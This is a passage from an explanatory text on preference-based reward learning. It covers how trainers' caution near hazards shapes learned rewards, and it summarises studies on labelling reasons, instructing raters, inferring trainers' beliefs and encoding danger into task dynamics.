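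A second person judged the same clips. Leaving out skipped pairs, the two disagreed on 2% of the pairs in which a clip was unsafe and 23% of those in which both were safe. Two people are a very small sample, but their answers suggest that trainers may agree much more about danger than about taste. The weaker label for matters of taste also limits the damage from careless answers. When the researchers scrambled 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car trained with safety reasons worsened less than the cars trained without them.

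On the two-route board, the effect would depend on what trainers call unsafe. If the 60% who favour the safe route accept that both routes are safe, each of their choices counts as 0.75. The other 40% count as 0.5, so the average is 0.65 and the reward gap is 0.62, less than half the earlier 1.39. Even if every trainer chose the safe route every time, the gap would stop at $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The reward gap for a fall into a pit has no such limit, so the program can distinguish a mild preference from a disaster. But if trainers call the walk beside the pits unsafe, their choices count fully and the gap is 1.39 again. Kazantzidis and colleagues treat positions near a cliff as unsafe, because nobody can collect examples of a real car going over one.

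Instead of a warning, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". Their data came from 350 comparisons of a simulated robot driving around obstacles. The reward model had to predict both the choice and the reasons, and the robot then trained on its ordinary task reward plus a share of the learned one. Some versions also included a penalty on learned rewards that were large or changed abruptly from step to step. Three judges who didn't know which robot was which compared the results. These are the figures for the larger of the two shares tested:

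| What the reward model learned from | Distance kept from obstacles | Runs that reached the goal | Comparisons won with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a lot when the reward model was trained without the penalty. The penalty alone helped at least as much and required no extra input from people, and adding reasons to it made no clear difference to the judges' assessments. Results were similar with the smaller share. Reasons may therefore have worked mainly by keeping the reward model from fitting its few comparisons too closely, and less by adding information about what people cared about.

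A tag such as "safe clearance" also doesn't record why the trainer wants clearance. The trainer may think that the ground is slippery, that the agent is still clumsy, or that a machine ought to keep its distance on principle. Only the last reason describes what the trainer wants, and only that belongs in the reward. More specific tags could separate these reasons if people know their own reasons, but the experiments with southern routes give cause to doubt that they do.

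### Instructing the trainer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the program's formula and tried to bring people's choices closer to it, using the delivery van game described earlier. The formula assumed that people compare either summed reward or regret.

In the first experiment, one of these numbers appeared beside each clip, but people weren't told to use it. About 40 people saw each display and 42 saw none. Both displays moved people's choices significantly towards the matching formula. This shows that people are easy to influence, but designers who could calculate the numbers would already have the reward, so they wouldn't need trainers.

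The second experiment used lessons instead of the display. Ten people learned to work out the "score so far" and ten learned to work out the "biggest possible final score", which on this board ranks clips in the same order as regret. They practised on 18 pairs, with corrections on the last 12, and then judged 50 new ones. Their choices fitted the formula they had learned significantly better than those of ten untrained people. Some practice pairs had equal scores so far, so the lessons also covered ties. When another set of trainees moved on to a different game with a spaceship, the lesson about the score so far still had an effect, but the regret lesson did not. This may be because the regret lesson was tiring, as those trainees found it harder to stay focused.

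The easiest change was to the wording of the question. Three groups of nine people each answered a different version: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect, and it was small. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to steer people towards one formula significantly moved them towards another.

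These groups were very small and selected. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the data of 19 of the 49 people in the main experiment with lessons, and 33 of the 60 in the first experiment with questions, because those people had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. Better agreement with a formula also did not always produce a better reward. People trained to use the score so far followed it closely, yet the van learned less from them than from untrained people.

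A designer could use such lessons to remove the preference for the safe route, since a trainer who has learned to compare only scores should call the two routes equal. But the trainer may have been right to worry. If the ground is slippery and the designers don't know it, the trainer's reluctance is a warning, and the lesson suppresses it. The experiment gives some support to this concern. People who had learned to go by the score so far applied that rule even though they rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7. Those who had learned the rule based on regret rated their agreement with it at 6.3.

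Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their wishes, not the wishes themselves. They leave risk aversion out of their formulas, but suggest that the same techniques could steer people towards formulas that include it. That would answer part of the objection. Regret already accounts for slipping if the dynamics include it, so a trainer who has learned to judge by regret and knows how slippery the ground is should still choose the safe route.

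Teaching trainers about the ground doesn't help when the designers are wrong about it, because they would teach the trainers their mistake. A safer plan is to collect some answers before any teaching. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose gathering several sets of answers under different instructions, since each set carries different information. If untrained people avoid the pits and trained people don't, the designers have a reason to check the ground.

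### Estimating what trainers believe

A program can also try to learn the trainer's picture of the world. *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes work with Yu Zhang, describes a method called GeReL. The robot performs a random set of behaviours, and a person rates each one. The program assumes that the ratings depend on what the person wants and how the person thinks the robot's world works, neither of which it can observe directly. It starts with a rough guess about each and revises both together as ratings come in.

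Gong tested GeReL on a simulated navigation task, where the true reward and the simulated person's belief are both known, and compared it with methods that included standard reward learning. In a study with people, a robot fetched coffee in sun or rain, with or without an umbrella. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others saw a wheeled one perform the same behaviours, so that the robot's appearance could change what they believed about it. Before the demonstrations, Gong asked participants directly about their beliefs and wishes. Outside the simulation, these answers were the only way to check the program's estimates.

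A later chapter of the thesis extends the idea to pairwise comparisons. It uses simulated people, as Marklund and Van Roy did with the related method described earlier.

Suppose that trainers choose the safe route on the two-route board 80% of the time, a gap of 1.39 points. One explanation is that they believe the agent has a 1.4% chance of falling at each of the five squares beside the pits, which makes the risky route worth 1.39 points less. Another is that they are sure it won't fall but dislike each of those squares by 0.28 points. Any mixture of the two fits equally well. More answers to the same question can't separate these explanations, because the data provide only one number and there are two to estimate.

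Some new questions would not help distinguish the two explanations. With ten squares beside the pits instead of five, for example, both predict that trainers would choose the safe route about 94% of the time. A better question changes something that matters only to trainers who expect falls. If the penalty for a fall were 100 points instead of 10, those trainers should choose the safe route more than 99.9% of the time, while trainers who merely dislike the squares should still choose it 80% of the time, unless their dislike grows with the penalty.

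When the data can't be used to distinguish between belief and reward, the program's conclusion depends on its starting guess. Gong tested several starting guesses for the navigation task. Designers can improve the guess by asking trainers how likely they think a fall is. Shaheen and colleagues did this in the elf experiment, and the answers predicted people's feedback.

### Writing the danger into the task

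If the danger is real, the simplest remedy is for the designers to include it in their description of the task. If the simulator gives the agent a 1% chance of falling at each square beside a pit, the risky route is worth about 9 and the safe one is still worth 10. The routes are no longer tied, so trainers who favour the safe one now agree with the stated reward.

This also helps in RLHF, where there may be no stated reward to correct. Designers can add the chance of falling to the dynamics the program assumes. Under the regret account, choosing the risky route is then a mistake, so the program can explain the trainers' choices without wrongly inferring that they dislike certain squares. Under the summed-reward account it still can't, because two walks that both end safely at the goal earn the same total reward.

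Designers could instead deduct points for every square beside a pit. This also breaks the tie, but the deduction doesn't depend on how bad a fall would be. Like the learned penalty described earlier, it could also lead an agent to jump into one pit to avoid walking past many others. A chance of falling never has this effect, because an agent that keeps walking might still reach the goal. A deduction makes more sense when closeness is bad in itself, for example when a robot frightens people by passing near them.

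To write the danger down, designers have to know what it is and roughly how large it is. They can measure it for a robot on a known floor. If the robot takes 1,000 steps without slipping, the chance of a slip is probably below 0.3% per step, which would lower the value of the risky route by at most about 0.3 points. Designers should also know whether the danger will last. If the agent falls only because it is still exploring, a permanent chance of falling in the simulator would leave it too cautious once it stops exploring. Counting the falls that happen during training would be more accurate.

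Nobody can list in advance every hazard in city traffic, or in a language model's answers to millions of people, so designers need people to point hazards out. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) proposes a robot that uses several kinds of feedback to learn a separate penalty for unsafe behaviour. The robot chooses which situations to ask about and what kind of answer to request, taking into account how much effort each question takes to answer.
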